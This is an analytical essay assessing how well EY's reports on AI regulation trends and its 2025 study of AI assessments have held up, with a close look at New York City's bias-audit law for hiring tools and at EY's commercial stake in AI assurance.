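EY offered the 2024 edition as a snapshot, and its description of early 2024 was mostly accurate. Canada's bill was still pending and Biden's order was in force. EY could not have known that both would be gone within a year or so. Its few explicit forecasts have proved fairly accurate. It was uncertain whether Congress would pass major new legislation, and there is still no comprehensive federal law. It expected most provisions of the AI Act to take effect by 2026. The Commission's timeline does schedule most of the rules for August 2026, but the EU has postponed the high-risk tier, which by EY's own account carries most of the obligations.

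Still, calling something a trend suggests that it will continue, and EY urged governments and companies to plan around all six. In a copy of EY's website saved on 29 August 2026, *How to navigate global trends in Artificial Intelligence regulation*, by Morini Bianzino, Delarue and colleagues, still presented the six trends as current. It described some EU members as wanting freer police use of facial recognition while the European Parliament wanted tight limits in the AI Act. The Act had been in force for two years by then, but an executive who relied on the article would have thought that Europe was still debating it.

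**Consistency with the OECD principles** is too broad a trend to test. The principles aren't binding, so they are compatible with a law with fines in the EU, a law without penalties in Japan and the absence of an AI law in Canada. EY counted Biden's order as evidence for the trend because its aims matched the OECD's. By that logic, the order's revocation should count as evidence against the trend, but the US could revoke it without breaking any commitment to the OECD. The pattern since 2024 fits what most policymakers in EY's 2020 survey expected, which was that countries would share standards but implement them differently.

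The claim that all eight jurisdictions were taking a **risk-based approach** has weakened. EY defined the term as assigning compliance obligations by a system's use and risk. The EU and Korea meet that definition, and China meets it in part. Canada, one of EY's two main examples, has dropped its bill. Japan's law has no tiers of duties, and the US has returned to voluntary guidance at federal level. The EU's delay is weaker evidence against the trend than it looks, because the Omnibus changed the Act's dates but kept its risk-based rules, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*. All eight still qualify only if voluntary guidance counts, as it did for EY.

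EY was right about the trend towards **sectoral rules alongside horizontal ones**, though the two kinds don't always fit together as neatly as it supposed. Some EU sectoral laws made similar demands to the AI Act's, and the EU had to deal with this overlap in the Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a mechanism for limiting the Act in such cases, in sectors including medical devices, toys and lifts. The EU went further with machinery, exempting it from direct application of the Act and letting the Commission write AI safety requirements under the machinery regulation instead. The machinery regulation was EY's own example of a European sectoral rule, and it has partly replaced the horizontal one. A manufacturer of industrial robots may well prefer this, since it has one set of product rules to follow instead of two.

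**Links with other areas of law** have become more important than EY suggested, and EY understated this trend more than any of the others. EY expected AI rules to prompt changes in data, cybersecurity and online content law. In Canada, privacy and online safety bills have taken the place of a general AI law, and the five jurisdictions in Cullen's second group regulate AI through amended laws or secondary rules. Copyright has become a subject of its own. EY mentioned intellectual property only in passing, but Cullen's December 2025 edition found that some governments let rights holders opt out of AI training, some left the matter to the courts, and some broadly permitted training. Many places had not settled whether copyright protects AI-generated output.

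EY was right that governments were moving toward **regulatory sandboxes**, but they have moved more slowly than planned. In December 2025, Cullen found AI sandboxes available or proposed in eight of its 14 jurisdictions, and only narrower pilots for particular sectors in others. The number running is probably lower, since the count includes schemes that no firm has yet entered. The Omnibus gave EU members until August 2027 to set theirs up, a year longer than the original Act allowed. These counts reflect government support for sandboxes and don't measure whether the schemes work.

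The new trend, **international collaboration on frontier models**, has held up worst, although the collaboration did not stop. Seoul hosted the next summit in May 2024, where 16 AI companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. EY expected France to host another "AI Safety Summit" at the end of 2024, but it took place in Paris in February 2025 as the "AI Action Summit". The US declined to sign the declaration, as did the UK, which had hosted the Bletchley summit. New Delhi followed in February 2026 with an "AI Impact Summit". The agenda had widened from the dangers of frontier models to investment, access and development. The most durable product of Bletchley has been the scientific report that Britain promised there, which an international group of experts published in full in January 2025 and again in 2026.

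Talks between the US and China have since revived part of the original agenda. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

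An incident channel could do more for safety than the Bletchley Declaration did, because officials can use it on the day something goes wrong. But it connects only two governments. EY described 28 countries moving towards a common baseline for AI rules, and the summits since Bletchley have not produced that baseline.

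## The 2025 study of AI assessments, EY's interest and the reports' readers

In its 2023 report, EY used New York City's law on automated hiring tools as evidence of a trend it thought governments shared. In its 2025 study, *AI assessments*, it used the same law to show how much their rules differ. EY published the study jointly with ACCA and the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), the worldwide body for the accountancy profession. The study has a June 2025 copyright line but cites a White House plan dated 23 July, so EY probably revised it that summer. An appendix still describes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models as unpublished, although the code had come out on 10 July.

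EY defines AI assessments as "structured evaluations of a defined subject matter" that lead to a judgement or conclusion. It chose this broad term because policymakers use "audit", "assurance", "certification" and "verification" almost interchangeably.

### Three types of assessment

Suppose a retailer uses software to score job applicants. A governance assessment would look at how the retailer manages the software, for example whether anyone is responsible for handling complaints about it. A conformity assessment would check whether the software complies with a particular law or standard. A performance assessment would measure how well the software works, including its accuracy and whether it discriminates.

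The retailer could do well on one kind of assessment and badly on another. It might have an attentive oversight committee and still use software that gives lower scores to older applicants, if nobody had tested for age bias. When a vendor tells an employer that a tool has "passed an AI audit", the employer should ask which kind of audit it was.

EY accepts that the types overlap. It gives the example of checking a company's AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for such systems. This check assesses both governance and conformity. New York's bias audit also fits two types, since employers need it to comply with the law but it measures performance.

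### Comparing four frameworks

EY's main table covers two laws, a voluntary code and a guide. It has no row for legal force, although EY distinguishes mandatory frameworks from voluntary ones in the text. The version below adds that row.

| | EU AI Act | G7 code of conduct | UK assurance toolkit | New York City Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary | Guidance | Binding |
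| Aim | Protect safety, security and fundamental rights | Promote safe and trustworthy AI | Help people who assess AI | Protect job applicants from bias |
| What the assessor examines | Quality management and technical documentation | Not specified | Data, model or governance, depending on the technique | The tool's outcomes |
| Method | Check against the Act's requirements | Little detail | A range of techniques | Selection or scoring rates for each group |
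| Who assesses | The company itself, or a third party for some systems | Not specified | Depends on the type | An independent third party |

EY found "significant variation" in every aspect of the frameworks it surveyed, from their scope to the qualifications they require of assessors. Some of this variation comes from EY's choice of examples. A law that requires one specific test will differ from a guide to many techniques, and the G7 code has no entry for two of the aspects. Rules on bias in hiring are fairer to compare because they have the same aims.

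### Bias audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies in New York City from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) sets penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and counts each day of unlawful use as a separate violation.

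The main result of an audit is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the highest share for any group. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, meaning the tool selects them at 84% of the rate of white applicants. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

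The auditor also has to calculate ratios for combinations of sex and race, and some of these groups are very small. In the city's example, the tool selected seven of the 17 Native American women, giving them the lowest ratio, 0.789. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been about 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these women are 0.7% of the 2,571 applicants. Without them, every ratio in the example is above 0.8. Under federal guidelines, a ratio below that level is generally regarded as evidence of adverse impact. Two auditors could follow the rules on the same data and report different lowest ratios, although a summary must give the size and selection rate of any group the auditor leaves out.

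Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio. Under it, an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can publish the result and keep using the tool, but rejected candidates could still sue under other discrimination laws.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, also targets bias but requires different evidence. According to EY, it requires impact assessments that cover a system's purpose, data, risk of discrimination and monitoring plans. The EU classifies hiring software as high-risk, and the maker generally checks its own quality management and documentation. Under these three laws, a company selling one hiring tool would need ratios calculated by an outside auditor in New York, a written risk analysis in Colorado and a technical file in the EU.

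All three requirements are consistent with the OECD's principle of fairness, so EY could count them as agreement when it compared principles in 2023. In 2025 it compared what an assessor has to do, which showed how the requirements differ. The two findings are compatible, but the second is more useful to a company working out its costs.

EY's other American example wrongly describes Illinois as requiring bias assessments, though correcting it strengthens EY's point about variation. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, the Illinois amendments that took effect in January 2026 ban discriminatory uses of AI and require employers to give notice when they use it. An Illinois employer might test its tool to make sure it complies with the ban, but the law doesn't require a test.

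New York's law is also vaguer and narrower than EY's table suggests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, notes that the rules do not settle whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. They also let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits measure only one kind of bias, and only by race and gender. A tool that rejected every applicant with a disability could still have perfect ratios. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score and an interview equal weight can avoid the audit.

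Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, and the 116 they found covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. This figure doesn't measure compliance, because some of the other companies may not use a tool that the law covers. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. EY's table compares what the rules require, so an executive reading it would not learn how seldom the city enforced them.

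### What EY recommends, and what it sells

EY wants every assessment framework to define what the assessor examines, how, and who is qualified to do it. For the method, it cites ISAE 3000 (Revised), an international standard that accountants use for assurance on matters other than past financial statements. Under it, the assessor gathers evidence, compares the subject with set criteria and states a conclusion. For professional accountability, EY cites the accountancy profession's international code of ethics as an example.

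An appendix describes how an assessor could use ISAE 3000 to check a company's AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001. Such a check would help a business customer find out whether the company manages AI in a recognised way, but a job applicant could not use it to find out whether the company's hiring tool had treated her fairly.

EY sells assessments of this kind. In June 2025, Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing to launch AI assurance services, according to the Financial Times article *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025). The firms hoped to repeat the profits they had made from auditing companies' environmental and social data. Marie-Laure Delarue, who heads EY's assurance business, wrote the foreword to the 2025 study and co-wrote the 2023 report. When the study came out, she described a "growing demand for trust services" that matched what EY already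 offered (quoted in Accounting Today, *The three ways to assess AI*).

In April 2026, EY (2026) announced assurance services covering AI governance, risk management and controls, for companies it audits and for others. Its current sales page, *Trusted AI that helps organizations scale with confidence*, promotes AI governance as a competitive advantage.

The 2023 report was less openly commercial, but its advice to companies already included EY's own Trusted AI framework, under the heading "leading practices". One of the framework's six elements is an independent audit by a third party.

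### How far to discount the advice

The main reason for caution is that EY stands to earn money if governments and companies take its advice, and it offers little evidence that assessments work. The 2025 study argues that they are needed by citing an OECD count of AI incidents, which rose from 32 in November 2022 to 614 in January 2025. The OECD compiles the count from news reports, so some of the rise may reflect greater press interest after ChatGPT. EY also cites its own poll, in which 58% of people worried that organisations weren't holding themselves accountable for harmful uses of AI. Neither figure shows that assessed systems do less harm, and EY cites no study that tested this.

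The advice on who should do the work also favours EY's profession. Six of the study's seven named authors work for EY and the seventh works for ACCA. In another foreword, IFAC's chief executive writes that accountants are "already equipped to evaluate systems". According to Accounting Today, two North American accountancy bodies made a similar case in their own report, warning that technology consultancies might not follow the same professional standards. That may be true, but a consultancy may also know more about how to test a model.

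EY has a good claim to expertise, though. Accountants have long gathered evidence and reported on companies that pay them, under rules meant to keep them independent. Germany's institute of public auditors already has a standard for voluntary audits of AI systems, which covers ethical, legal and security requirements as well as performance. EY also wants assessors to have technical knowledge of AI, so an accounting qualification alone would not be enough.

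The 2025 study is fairly restrained, given that EY sells AI assessments. EY asks governments to consider voluntary or mandatory assessments without insisting on either, and accepts that companies can do some of them internally. It warns that a model's results can drift over time, making an assessment out of date, and that words such as "fairness" may be too vague to assess. It also asks governments to make their standards compatible to reduce the cost of assessments. That could mean less repeat work for firms like EY, although cheaper assessments might also attract more customers.

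The factual comparisons deserve more trust than the recommendations, mainly because anyone can check them against the laws. EY's entries on New York are accurate, but its statement about Illinois is wrong. EY also wrongly attributes the International Panel on the Information Environment, an independent scientific body, to the UN. These look like careless mistakes, and EY would gain little from misdescribing laws that its clients can look up.

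Some of the recommendations also have independent support. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* found that New York's rules have the same gaps on evidence and method that EY criticizes more generally. The advice about qualified assessors warrants the most skepticism because EY has the most direct interest in it.

New York's independence rules disqualify an auditor who has helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or who has a direct financial interest in the employer or the vendor. If EY's consultants had helped a retailer build its hiring software, EY could not audit that software. The 2025 study says that assessors should be free of conflicts of interest, but does not discuss how a firm that sells both advice and assurance would manage its own conflicts.

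### Who read the reports

The 2023 report got press attention after President Biden signed his executive order on AI the following month. VentureBeat, a technology news site, wrote that the report was "receiving renewed interest", but did not say who was interested. It said the order had made EY's analysis of the US outdated, a fair criticism regarding the reporting of safety tests. VentureBeat also said EY viewed the US approach as "light-touch". EY's own phrase was "deliberate but measured steps", and EY had noted that federal officials were considering further measures.

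The British white paper on AI came out six months before EY's report, but VentureBeat also listed it among developments since the report. EY knew about the white paper, because in July EY and ACCA had published a 26-page critique of it, *Building The Foundations For Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Brand, Mainelli and Maher, 2023). Shawn Maher, EY's head of public policy, was an author of both the critique and the September report, which left the white paper out. VentureBeat may have noticed the omission and assumed that the white paper was new. The white paper has five principles, but VentureBeat gave it four, including proportionality and ethics, which aren't among the five.

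EY has presented its work directly to policy audiences. Digital Watch's *How do you embed trust and confidence in AI?* (2020) reports that Catherine Kummer of EY's public policy team described the survey of policymakers and companies at an online internet governance session in November 2020. Another speaker, Parminder Jeet Singh of the Indian nonprofit IT for Change, said that regulation also had to deal with power, economics and equality. EY's survey had asked about ethical principles, few of which concerned who controls the technology.

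Ansgar Koene, EY's leader on AI ethics and regulation, was due to speak in Cartagena on 4 September 2023 on "Global trends in AI regulation and associated technology standards". His talk is listed in *The transformative power of emerging technologies on the economy and society* (2023), the agenda for a workshop held by Colombia's communications regulator, the CRC. The other speakers included officials from the OECD and the World Bank and staff from Google and Microsoft, and EY also had a place on a panel about Latin America. The agenda is good evidence that a regulator in a region EY's comparison left out thought EY worth hearing, but it does not show whether Colombia used anything Koene said.

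Singapore's accountancy institute republished EY's article on the six trends, *Navigating Global Trends In AI Regulation*, with permission. The article reached accountants, who may have to advise companies on AI rules. EY wrote the text, so its republication is not an independent assessment.

The closest EY came to an official policy document was the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, a voluntary guide for organisations in Southeast Asia that includes EY as one of six case studies (ASEAN, 2024). The case study appears in an annex as an illustration of one company's practice. It describes EY's Trusted AI framework and how EY sorts models into high, medium and low risk. In the introduction, ASEAN names Singapore's framework and texts from the OECD, UNESCO and the EU, but none of EY's reports. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, led the drafting, according to its *ASEAN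 Working Group on AI Governance*. Even without any help from EY, that could explain why the guide resembles Singapore's own rules.

Official papers that cite the 2023 report are hard to find. Officials may have read it without citing it, but that would leave no evidence that they relied on it. Xia and colleagues did discuss EY's survey of risk assessment methods in their own study, though as earlier work to improve on.

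EY has also tried to influence policy by answering government consultations. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023), a July letter to the Australian minister responsible for AI policy, EY urged the government to set up a framework for safe and responsible AI. It also answered a request for comments on AI accountability from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. EY lists that response on its website alongside two on British policy.

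The American agency had asked how audits and assurance could promote trust in AI. In March 2024 it recommended more independent evaluation and said that some accountability measures should be compulsory. The recommendations suited EY, but that alone does not show that EY's comment influenced them, since the agency had received more than 1,400 comments.
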